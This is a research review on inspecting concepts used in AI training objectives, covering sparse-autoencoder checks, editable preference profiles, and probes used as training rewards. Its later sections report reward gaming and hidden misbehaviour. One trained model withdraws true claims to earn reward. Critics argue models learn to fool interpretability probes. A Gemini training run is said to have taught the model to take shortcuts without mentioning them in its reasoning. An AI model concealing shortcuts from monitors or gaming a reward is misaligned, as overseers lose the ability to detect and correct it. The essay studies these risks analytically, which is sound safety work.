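Both studies used language models to write and score labels, and recent work gives reasons to be careful with such scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of check that some saliency maps had failed. They replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model label the features. To score a label, the same language model read text with some tokens marked and judged whether they were the ones the label predicted.

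In many settings, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a network fresh noise in place of each token, so they did carry some information. But the features of random networks tended to respond to only one or a few particular tokens, which made them easy to describe correctly. Features of trained networks became more abstract in later layers, and the scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

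So a label can correctly describe what activates a feature even if the feature reveals nothing that the network learned. This matters a great deal when inspecting the inside of a reward model, including designs that compute a reward directly from SAE features. It matters less for preference data, where the reviewer uses the network only to find out how the answers differ.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE rebuilds the model's activations from a set of directions, one for each feature. In one version, the researchers gave every feature a random direction and let training change it only slightly. A language model using labels for these features could tell text that activated a feature from text that didn't 87% of the time, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. The randomised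 and normal SAEs also performed about equally well at detecting concepts and editing the facts a model stated.

The rule allowed a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which is more than "slightly" and leaves room for real learning. Scores fell further when the researchers completely fixed the random weights that determine which text activates each feature, with only about 30% of the labels scoring above 70%. The experiment shows that a high score is weak evidence that an SAE is fully trained, but it doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones.

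They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions to count how many an SAE recovered. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the directions. The fourth found 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions.

A reviewer who relied on such an SAE would never see most of the rare concepts. The SAEs for preference data had a different task, with 32 features for 1,536 numbers, so these percentages do not apply to them. But a list of 32 features also has little room for a concept that occurs in one answer in a thousand, and an optimiser may select for exactly such cases.

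Some labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian subjects almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A rater would find that label very clear. Another feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase almost perfectly in English but was not active on its French translation. A developer who blocked this feature to keep the concept out of an objective would have blocked the concept only in English.

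Their main experiment compared probes trained on SAE features with a simple baseline, probes trained directly on a language model's activations, across 113 classification tasks. Adding the SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement, even when data were scarce or some labels were wrong. SAE features revealed a flaw in one dataset, where text written by AI was more likely to end in a full stop than text written by people. The researchers also found this flaw with an ordinary probe by looking at what activated it most.

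### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Defenders of SAEs accept most of these results but think they concern the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), who include two of the researchers behind the preference study, distinguish in *Position* between acting on concepts people have already named and discovering new ones. The first kind of task includes detecting a given concept or making a model talk about it. SAEs have done worse than simple methods at these tasks, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. But a simple probe needs examples of a concept, so a developer can't use it to find out which concept to look for.

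Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. If the feature's label was wrong, the supposed pattern will not appear in the labeled data.

In the Diplomacy study, the agent received a small reward for each message it sent, and an SAE feature suggested that it had begun sending duplicates. Another feature suggested that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues confirmed both with a plain text search, so nobody had to trust the SAE or anyone's rating of it. A developer could have used the finding to correct the reward.

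The preference study also supports the claim about discovery. Movva and colleagues compared their SAE method with Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to read preference data and propose principles that explain the choices. They tested the ten main features from each method on each of five datasets. Of each method's 50 features, 43 from the SAEs significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena.

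An inspection gate involves both kinds of task. A reviewer needs a list of concepts, which an SAE can help supply, and then has to keep the rejected ones out of the objective. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the researchers used the feature's values to choose the 1,000 pairs whose labels they reversed. That worked for refusals, but with the living-room feature it would have missed every pair in French. The defenders' advice suggests that it is safer to label the pairs for refusals directly and reverse the choices those labels identify.

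Reviewers can directly label only the concepts that the SAE proposes. For HH-RLHF, the SAE's features left 70% of the reward model's improvement over chance unexplained, so a reviewer who has checked every feature still doesn't know what accounts for that 70%.

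## People edit what a preference model inferred about them

The experts who reviewed preference data had to judge what other people liked. People might review concepts better when the concepts describe their own tastes. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, built a preference model that displays what it inferred from a person's choice, such as "You love emotional depth". The person can reject or change the inference before it affects the model. In one version of an experiment with films, people preferred profiles that included their edits and rated the resulting predictions as more accurate, although the edits had not improved the model's predictions of their choices.

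The researchers used the model to predict choices, not to train an agent. But the model has the same mathematical form as the reward models used to train chatbots, so people could review a chatbot's objective in a similar way.

### Finding dimensions that people can read

Any two options differ in many ways, and one choice doesn't reveal which difference mattered. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably wanted small classes, and probably didn't care that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. A standard preference model has no such common sense. It represents each option by an embedding, here a list of 4,096 numbers, and treats all the differences between two embeddings as equally plausible reasons. Language models usually give sensible reasons when asked to explain a choice in words, so Wojtowicz and colleagues used one to build a short list of named dimensions. The procedure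 has five stages:

1. The researchers draw 100 pairs of options from a collection, such as a set of films. Some pairs have similar embeddings and others very different ones, so that the reasons cover both subtle and obvious differences.
2. A language model writes five reasons for choosing each option in a pair. It has to state them generally enough to apply to other pairs, as in "Values historical authenticity and period detail".
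3. The language model merges the reasons into about 50 themes, and then turns the main themes into dimensions. Each dimension has a name and a description of its low and high ends.
4. For each dimension, the language model compares pairs of options and picks the one with more of the quality. It judges each pair twice, in both orders, and the researchers discard inconsistent answers. A statistical fit turns the remaining comparisons into a score for every option.
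5. A regression finds the direction among the 4,096 numbers that best predicts those scores. The preference model can then measure the dimension in any option from its embedding.

The researchers used ten dimensions for films, including emotional depth, action intensity, humour intensity and historical authenticity. The ten for moral dilemmas included moral integrity, privacy and financial prudence.

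### One choice between two films

The model describes a choice by a list u of the differences between the two options on the ten dimensions. A person's preferences are a list of ten weights, θ. The probability that the person chooses the first option is

P = σ(u · θ)

where σ turns any number into a probability. After each choice, the interface shows the three dimensions on which the options differ most, relative to the usual range for each dimension. For films, it fills in one of five levels: "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" or "love". The level depends only on how the chosen film differs from the rejected one.

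Each level stands for a number. For each dimension, the software averages the numbers that the person has accepted or selected, counting a removed inference as zero. It then rescales the ten averages so that their overall size matches the weights it would have learned from the choices alone. The result, θ̄, represents the preferences the person has stated. The final weights minimise

loss = −Σ log P(choice made) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

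The first term favours weights that make the person's actual choices likely. The second penalises large weights, which would otherwise fit a few choices too closely. The third pulls the weights towards what the person stated. μ sets the strength of that pull, so the edits have no effect if μ is zero.

Suppose someone chooses *The Color Purple* over the parody *Meet the Spartans*. The language model gave these two films as examples of high and low emotional depth, but the numbers here are invented. *The Color Purple* scores 2 higher on emotional depth, 1 lower on humour and 1 higher on historical authenticity, and the five levels stand for −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The interface then infers that the person loves emotional depth, isn't into humour and likes historical authenticity. In fact, this person enjoys comedies and just didn't want to watch this one. They could remove the inference about humour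 or change it to "like". With λ = 0.1 and μ = 1, the weights are:

| Dimension | Difference between the films | Weight from the choice alone | Humour removed | Humour changed to "like" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional depth | 2 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Humour | −1 | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.36 |
| Historical authenticity | 1 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

If the next two films differ only by 2 in humour, the model gives the funnier one a 27% chance of being chosen, based on the earlier choice alone. Removing the inference raises this to 47%, and changing it to "like" raises it to 67%. Without the edit, the model would have needed more choices to correct its mistake.

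### Two preregistered experiments

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. They registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person did five practice trials to learn what the dimensions meant, then made 20 choices. The dilemma group chose which of two actions was more ethical or understandable, and the film group chose which film they would rather watch right then.

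The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. One group only made choices, another could affirm or remove each inference, and the third could move each inference to any of the five levels. The researchers then put each person's data into two models. For the choice-only group, they compared the named dimensions with ten random directions. For the other two, they compared the named dimensions with and without the edits.

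They tested three hypotheses. The first was that the new model would predict choices more accurately. To measure this, they fitted it to 19 of a person's choices and predicted the remaining one, repeating this for each choice. The second was that people would prefer the profile based on their edits to the other model's profile when they saw the two side by side. The third was that people would rate the new model's predictions as more accurate. Each person rated one prediction from each model on a scale from 1 to 6, for pairs chosen mainly because the models disagreed about them.

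| Condition | People | Accuracy, tuned settings | Accuracy, live settings | Preference for profile | Rating of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, named dimensions | 153 | +8.1* | +7.3* | Not tested | +1.46* |
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | 146 | +4.5* | +1.8* | +0.47* | +0.43* |
| Dilemmas, five levels | 151 | +2.3* | +1.1 | +0.64* | +0.81* |
| Films, named dimensions | 152 | +6.8* | +4.6* | Not tested | +2.17* |
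| Films, affirm or remove | 151 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +1.07* | +0.70* |
| Films, five levels | 146 | +2.6* | +0.5 | +1.37* | +0.52* |

Accuracy is in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. The live settings are the values of λ and μ that produced the profiles and predictions people saw during the session. For the tuned settings, the researchers later chose the values that worked best for some participants and tested them on others.

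The named dimensions predicted choices clearly better than random directions, but random directions are a weak baseline. The researchers also compared them with the ten directions along which the options vary most, which have no names. The named dimensions predicted choices better than these on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy in either case.

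Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and helped less as it saw more. Of the two forms of editing, affirming or removing inferences improved accuracy more on dilemmas, while using the five levels improved it more on films.

Some of the gain may come from the penalty itself rather than from people's judgement. If a person affirms every inference, θ̄ is a rough average of how the chosen options differed from the rejected ones. Pulling the weights towards that average could improve predictions from only 20 choices, much as other penalties do. Neither experiment compared edited inferences with unedited ones used in the same way, and the paper does not report how often people removed or changed an inference. We therefore can't work out how many wrong inferences people kept or how many right ones they removed.

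### Approval without accuracy

For films, people who could affirm or remove inferences preferred their edited profiles by 1.07 points and rated the predictions 0.70 points higher. But measured accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower with the edits. The reported statistics are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 0.7, so any real improvement in accuracy was probably small.

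The split is wider at the live settings, the ones relevant to the profiles people judged. Neither form of editing reliably improved accuracy on films at those settings. But the film groups preferred their edited profiles about twice as strongly as the dilemma groups did, even though the dilemma groups' edits had improved accuracy more.

An edited profile includes the person's own statements, so it tends to match how they see themselves, whether or not that view predicts what they choose. Someone who thinks of themselves as a lover of serious drama might still pick an action film on most evenings. If they confirm the inferences about emotional depth and remove those about action, the edited profile will rank drama first. They will approve of it because they recognise themselves in it, but it will predict what they watch less well than a profile based only on their choices.

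This makes approval a poor measure of an inspection gate. Approval rises when a concept agrees with what the reviewer already believes, which is also how the human simulator in the SmartVault example would get approved. Developers who relied on approval in these experiments would not have noticed that affirming and removing inferences did not improve predictions about films. For dilemmas, they would have chosen the five levels, which people liked more but improved accuracy only about half as much, though the differences between those groups could be due to chance.

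People may have good reasons to prefer a profile that takes account of their corrections. They may value being heard and prefer the profile because it treats them fairly. They may also want a system to follow the tastes they endorse instead of the ones they act on, which is reasonable, particularly for moral dilemmas, where a considered principle arguably deserves more weight than a quick choice. If so, their approval measures something worth having, but it still isn't evidence that the profile is accurate. The experiment also asked people which profile felt more accurate, so its results can't separate these motives from a mistaken belief about accuracy.

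The ratings of predictions are harder to explain this way, because people usually know which of two films they would rather watch. The edited model may have been better on the pairs they rated, which were mostly new to them, even if it was no better on the original 20. However, people had just compared the two profiles, and they saw each prediction before giving an opinion, so they may have agreed with a prediction because it fitted their description of themselves. A better test would have people choose a film before seeing the prediction.

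People's edits may have been correct even though they did not improve accuracy. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated participants whose true preferences were known and who made a mistake on about one inference in ten. Under the live settings, the two forms of editing raised accuracy by 3.7 and 5.7 points on dilemmas, but each raised it by only 1.2 points on films. Mostly correct edits can therefore add little accuracy, and in such cases accuracy is a poor measure of how well people edited.

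### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale named one form of illusory understanding the *illusion of explanatory depth*. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants in their experiments learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked. After that, they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

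People rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason is that they confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves.

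*Broad effects of shallow understanding* presents three preregistered studies of how explaining something affects people's sense of what they know. After trying to explain how a zip works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. This challenges the usual account that explaining something exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of it. If the same happens with reviewers, asking them to write down what a concept means might make them more cautious about every concept without showing them which ones they have misunderstood.

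In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations of an AI model. Participants played lenders on an imaginary loan platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, such as education and credit history. The explanations used *Shapley values*, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the facts that produced it. For example, the average risk was 32%, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. A table of 16 applications showed facts that raised the risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue. Participants could load more applications or invent their own and see the model's predictions.

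A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it online by themselves. The online group first saw the predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations, described in writing how the model worked, and answered eight questions about what it would predict. Finally, they saw the right answers. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage, and the mean ratings were:

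| After this stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | Not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering the eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the right answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and the end of the study, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group lowered their rating. The groups had answered an average of 2.85 and 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, so they had learned something about the model. Many of their wrong answers were only one risk range away from the right one. But everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed.

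In the online group, neither writing a description nor answering questions about the model significantly lowered participants' confidence. Their confidence fell significantly only after they saw the right answers, when it dropped below its level before any explanation. The moderated group became less confident after writing, perhaps because they worked harder at it. They spent an average of 10.9 minutes on the description, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group. An inspection gate that relies on reviewers to notice their own confusion may therefore work when they are supervised but fail when they work alone.

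Chromik and colleagues suggest that people who can name a system's parts may assume they know how the parts work together. People could make the same assumption about a profile that lists emotional depth and humour. A person might recognise both words without realising that their liking for humour disappears in long films, an interaction that a list of separate weights cannot express. The illusion may also be stronger when an explanation seems to come from an authority. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that people can mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, and predicts that such illusions will increase as information becomes easier to get from external sources.

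This psychology makes the film result less surprising, but the same illusion may not have caused it. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't ask people to explain their profiles or predict what the model would do with them. They also didn't tell people how often each profile had predicted their choices correctly, and in the loan study that kind of feedback finally reduced the online group's confidence. A fairer test of approval would show each person the profile's successes and failures on choices that weren't used to build it, then ask whether they still preferred it.

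### What people could not edit

A single language model wrote the reasons, condensed them into dimensions and scored the options. People could reject an inference but not add a dimension. Someone who chooses films for their actors would have found nothing about actors among the ten dimensions, even though the embeddings included the leading cast. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the dimensions may reflect the language model's biases, and they did not check the dimensions against an independent list.

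The names can also influence the edits. The language model described the low end of "moral integrity" as compromising one's ethics for convenience or gain. Few people would want to keep an inference that they downplay moral integrity, whatever they chose in the dilemmas, so some may have edited it to look better rather than to correct an error.

People also edited the name of a dimension, while the model used the direction that the regression had found. The name might not match the direction, because the regression had only 100 films, each described by 4,096 numbers. The practice trials offered a way to check this, since people judged which of two options had more of a quality and the software marked their answers against the language model's scores. The paper does not report how often the answers matched the scores.

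For chatbot answers, the case closest to a real reward model, 15 named dimensions captured only 6.2% of the variation among the embeddings, while the best 15 unnamed directions would have captured about 43%. Dimensions with low coverage can still be useful, because much of the variation may be irrelevant to anyone's preferences. The film dimensions covered only 14.6% and still predicted choices as well as the best unnamed directions did. But the researchers tested the film dimensions with people, whereas they evaluated the chatbot dimensions only by calculation, on 50 answers.

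Such a test would be worth running. One of the 15 dimensions was sustainability, and in the preference data that experts reviewed, people seemed to reject environmental advice because it was irrelevant to their questions. A user shown the inference that they disliked sustainability could have corrected it at once, and with more authority than the experts, because only the user knew why they had rejected the advice.

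People have the authority to decide what they want a system to do for them, but they often guess at the reasons for their past choices, much as an observer would. They have no special authority over factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault or a claim is false, so on such questions a profile that feels right to them could be wrong.

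## Using a probe for factual claims as a training reward

People can look up whether a claim is true, but doing so for millions of claims is expensive. The interpretability company Goodfire therefore trained probes to estimate the answer from a language model's activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) then used the probes' scores as the reward for further training. When the trained model ran together with the probes, its answers contained 58% fewer false claims than the original model's.

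Using a probe as a training reward puts a learned concept directly into an objective. The researchers checked the probes first, mostly with statistics, and more thoroughly than people checked most of the concepts in the earlier cases. The reward still taught the model to give up true claims. Critics of this kind of training expect models to learn to score well on the probes without becoming more accurate, and the checks couldn't show in advance whether that would happen.

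### From a claim to a reward

The model was Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. Prasad and colleagues had it write long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. A more capable Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out every checkable claim, about 65 per answer, and searched the web to check each one. It judged every claim twice, and the researchers treated a claim as undecided if the verdicts differed. Of almost five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and the rest were undecided.

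The researchers used these labels to train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate is 0.7 or more, the software shows Gemma the claim and prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct it. In a retraction, Gemma might write that it isn't familiar with a citation and that the reader should check it. A correction has to identify the error and replace it with something specific and true.

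Two more probes score the response, one for retractions and one for corrections. The researchers trained them on Gemini's grades for about 660,000 of Gemma's attempts to deal with false claims. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions.

In outline, the reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the probe score is the estimated probability that the response dealt with the false claim properly. The original Gemma rates legibility and relevance as 0 or 1, so they act as switches, except that an illegible response gets −0.2. Because retractions are easier, the researchers multiplied their scores by 0.65 and adjusted a penalty during training to aim for 60 corrections to every 40 retractions. A good correction with a probe score of 0.8 therefore earns 0.8, and a retraction with the same score earns 0.52 before the penalty.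 Maintaining the claim earns 0.

During training, the model wrote 32 responses to each flagged claim, and each of the 360 updates made the higher-scoring responses more likely. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the same text, not those of the model being trained.

### What the checks could reveal

Prasad and colleagues chose their probes mainly by AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy from the leakage experiments. The probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.94 on answers outside its training data. They then checked *calibration*, which means that about 80% of the claims given a 0.8 probability of being false should be false. Finally, they plotted the probes' predictions over sample text and looked for inconsistencies.

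A probe can do well on the first two tests without detecting whether any particular claim is true. Suppose 60 out of 100 citations are false, but only 10 out of 100 place names. A probe that detects only the type of claim could give every citation a 0.6 probability of being false and every place name 0.1. It would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of 0.77, but it could not distinguish real citations from invented ones. The actual probe scored much higher, so it probably detects more than the type of claim. Calculating the AUC separately for each type would show how much more.

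Neither test can reveal mistakes in the labels. If Gemini marks obscure but true claims as unsupported, a probe that does the same will score better than one that classifies them as true. A probe that predicts whether Gemini would find support for a claim fits the labels at least as well as one that detects whether the claim is false, much as the human simulator fits the answers of people judging the SmartVault.

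The researchers checked more than 500 random examples of Gemini's verdicts and grades by hand, repeating the web searches themselves. This was probably the most useful human inspection in the project, because a person with a search engine can usually find the right answer. But the paper does not report how many labels were wrong, though a sample of 500 would have been enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about two percentage points. Goodfire has also posted online a selection of answers from before and after training, so outsiders can repeat some of the checking.

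Looking at predictions on sample text can expose an obvious fault, such as a probe that responds to every capital letter. The paper gives no standard that a probe had to meet, so it is hard to say what other faults this check would catch. The researchers also made heatmaps of the words that the scoring probes attended to most. These were mainly names and the words relating them in successful responses, while a failed correction had more attention on punctuation. The researchers call this a coarse assessment, and the experiments with saliency maps suggest that nobody should rely on it for more than that.

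All these checks test what a model represents, which may differ from what it uses. A probe can find information in the activations that has no effect on the model's output. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change that part of the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

Gemma seems to have represented information about factual accuracy that it did not use when writing or rating its responses. The researchers had the untrained model write 256 responses to each flagged false claim. When they used the probes to choose one, 34% of the chosen responses dealt with the claim properly. When they used Gemma's own written ratings, 22% did, only slightly more than the 17% for a single response. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, suggests some possible reasons for this gap. Gemma may not reliably identify the task as one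 that calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction. Its earlier training may have rewarded confident answers, or it may check facts in a part of the network that has little influence on what it writes.

A probe can serve as a reward if the frozen copy of the model represents the difference between good and bad responses. But a reviewer who wants to know why a model made a claim needs evidence that the model used the information the probe reads.

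### Where the 58% came from

Gemini also judged the final results, on 999 questions set aside for testing. The paper's full results, averaged over three random seeds, give these numbers:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Percentage points of reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With retractions and corrections placed in the answer | 9.6 | 35 |
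| Allowing for the claims these dealt with | 7.4 | 13 |

On its own, the trained model makes only 10% fewer false claims. The other 48 points of the reduction require running the probes while the model writes. For the headline figure, the model also wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim, and the software chose one.

The largest part of the reduction, 35 points, is indirect, because the model makes fewer false claims after a correction appears in the middle of an answer. It no longer builds on the original error, and it may also become more careful in general. But Goodfire reports that the untrained model gets a 24.9% reduction in the same way. The total reduction is about 31% with the probes and inserted responses but no training, and about 57% with training and a single response to each claim. The reward therefore accounts for roughly 26 points, and the rest comes mainly from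 using the probes as a monitor.

The researchers also trained Gemma to imitate the graded examples, without a reward. This gave a 39% reduction under the same conditions, though they evaluated it with only one seed.

The probes are much cheaper than the grader they imitate, Gemini with web search. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 updates would have cost at least $344,064 with Gemini, about 90 times the $3,818 it cost with the probes. These figures leave out the cost of the labels. Checking five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and grading 660,000 responses takes about 1.65 million requests, which would cost about $58,000 at the same price of $35 per thousand. By this estimate, the first run cost a little under a fifth of what it would have with Gemini, and developers get the full saving only when they reuse the probes.

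### True claims that the model gave up

The probe for false claims sometimes flags a true one, and the model should then maintain the claim. The untrained model did so 37% of the time. This rate fell to 5% after 60 updates and to essentially zero by the end of training, when the model retracted or "corrected" almost every true claim that the probe flagged.

The reward made correcting or retracting a claim a better strategy than maintaining it, which always earned 0. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.1 on the probe scores to reduce noise, so any legible, specific correction earned at least 0.1 and any such retraction at least 0.065, however low the probe's original score. The scoring probes couldn't have prevented this, because their training examples contained only responses to false claims. Their validation examples had the same gap, so a reviewer couldn't have detected the problem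 from the probes' AUC or calibration.

In the final setup, the model correctly handled about 3.1 false claims per answer and wrongly withdrew about 0.9 true ones. The 58% figure already accounts for this loss. But a reader told that the model corrects its mistakes probably wouldn't expect it to withdraw one true claim for every three or four false ones it corrects.

A mistaken retraction can also ruin the rest of an answer. Asked about the real court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model correctly fixed one detail but later said it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written. The researchers saw such breakdowns in about 3% of answers.

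The probes may have measured what their names suggested, as "distance to the flag" did in the skiing game. The fault was in the rule that turned their scores into a reward. Before approving a concept for an objective, a reviewer therefore needs to see that rule and work out what reward it gives in cases the concept was not trained for.

### Did the model learn to please the probes?

Gemini's grades are evidence that the model did not game the probes, which would have raised their scores without improving its responses. Gemini judged the responses using web search and did not see the activations. With one response per claim, the share of correctly flagged false claims that the model dealt with properly rose from 17% to 52%. However, Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes. If it tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes could have learned to reward it, and Gemini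 would then have graded it as a success.

Prasad and colleagues also checked for other ways of cheating. A model could reduce its errors by making fewer claims, but the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini compared unlabeled answers from the original and trained models and chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time, so their quality was about equal. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. The largest fall was two points, on a test of general knowledge.

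The researchers also tested whether the scoring probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The model wrote 32 responses to each flagged false claim, and the software identified the most common type of response and chose the highest-scoring one of that type. About 55% of the chosen responses dealt with the claim properly, whether the probes ran on activations from the trained model or the frozen copy. The researchers concluded that training had not damaged the probes.

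This test could barely distinguish working probes from useless ones. A single response from the trained model, chosen without the probes, was good 52% of the time, so useless probes would have scored around 52% and working ones 55%. With the untrained model, the same procedure raised the success rate from 17% to 31%, so the probes had become much less useful for choosing between responses. The trained model's responses may have been more alike, or training may have removed the differences that the probes can detect, leaving failures that score as highly as successes. Measuring the scoring probes' AUC and calibration again on the trained model's responses would help to distinguish these explanations.

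The evidence is better for the probe that flags false claims, whose output was never used as the reward. At a threshold of 0.7, it caught 62% of false claims before training and 61% when applied to the trained model. Of the claims it flagged after training, 88% were false. When the answers contained inserted corrections, the share of false claims it caught fell slightly to 56%, and the share of flagged claims that were false fell to 85%.

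### The case against training on interpretability

Many people who work on AI safety think developers should never use a probe of a model's internal workings as a training reward. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two of them. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote. In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". He argued that developers should train only on a model's final output, because a model also trained on its internal workings will learn to hide them, and people will lose their way of detecting misbehavior.

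A model could satisfy a probe without improving, either by changing its activations so that the probe misreads them or by producing text that the probe scores too highly. Goodfire addresses the first problem by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model. No gradient passes through the probes to the model in training, so changing its own activations doesn't raise the model's reward unless its text changes too. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay by the company's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, accepts that simple versions of training against a probe fail in the way critics describe.

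The frozen copy does not stop the model from learning to produce responses that the probes overrate. The probes are fixed and make some errors, so the model gets more reward whenever it happens on such a response. This is the usual problem with optimising against an imperfect measure. Prasad and colleagues say further training might yet make evading the probes easier than learning the intended behaviour.

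The protection also has a drawback. The probes measure how the original Gemma represents a piece of text, not the activations of the model that wrote it. That is fine for judging a correction, since its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a model believes its own claims. If a model knowingly wrote something false, the probes could miss it if the frozen copy represented the text as true.

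### When the reward can change what it reads

Byrnes thinks the critics are right about straightforward training of language models, but argues that the harm depends on whether training can alter the representation used to compute the reward. His example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward must depend on something inside its own learned model of the world. Byrnes argues that this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes what a person wants but not directly what they believe, so it doesn't directly corrupt the belief it depends on.

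In a footnote added on 13 February, Byrnes concedes that training could indirectly encourage deception that doesn't set off the alarm. A system might already have one way of deceiving people that sets it off and another that doesn't. Training would not create the second, but if the system happened to use it, the reward would make it more likely to do so again. A partial version of the second method could also earn some reward and lead the system towards the full version step by step.

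Goodfire's pipeline meets Byrnes's condition during training, because the probes read a frozen copy of the model that nothing can alter. It stops meeting the condition once the probes read the trained model, which has no separate store of beliefs, and training could have changed any part of it. The probe for false claims still worked on the trained model in an experiment with one model and 360 updates, but the design does not guarantee this. The indirect route is open throughout, because training reinforces whatever responses score well.

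In a comment below the post, Byrnes agrees that there is no sharp line between a model with a probe attached and a model with an extra output. The reward models used for chatbots have the same structure, since they also compute a score from activations. On this view, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma against a fairly ordinary reward model, and the main risk to the reward is ordinary reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues argue that small probes have fewer ways to go wrong than a large reward model because they can only build on features that Gemma already has. Mowshowitz worries about an additional risk, which arises if people also rely on the probes to find out what the model is doing.

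McGrath suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for auditing the finished model. Tools for training have to use little compute, while an audit before release can use slow and thorough methods. He points out that the two sets may rest on the same assumptions about how models store information, which limits how independent they can be.

Goodfire's case was also an easy one because nothing in its reward favoured false claims, so training did not push the model to keep making them and hide them from the probes. Goodfire attributes its result to the model's behaviour being far easier to change than its representations. That may not hold when the unwanted behaviour is itself rewarded.

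### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes such a case. In one training run, Google penalised the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Google did not intend this, because people read the reasoning to find out what a model is doing.

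Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run that no production model came from. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the model's reasoning, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

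If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, the number that the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the model's reasoning would have thought it was going well.

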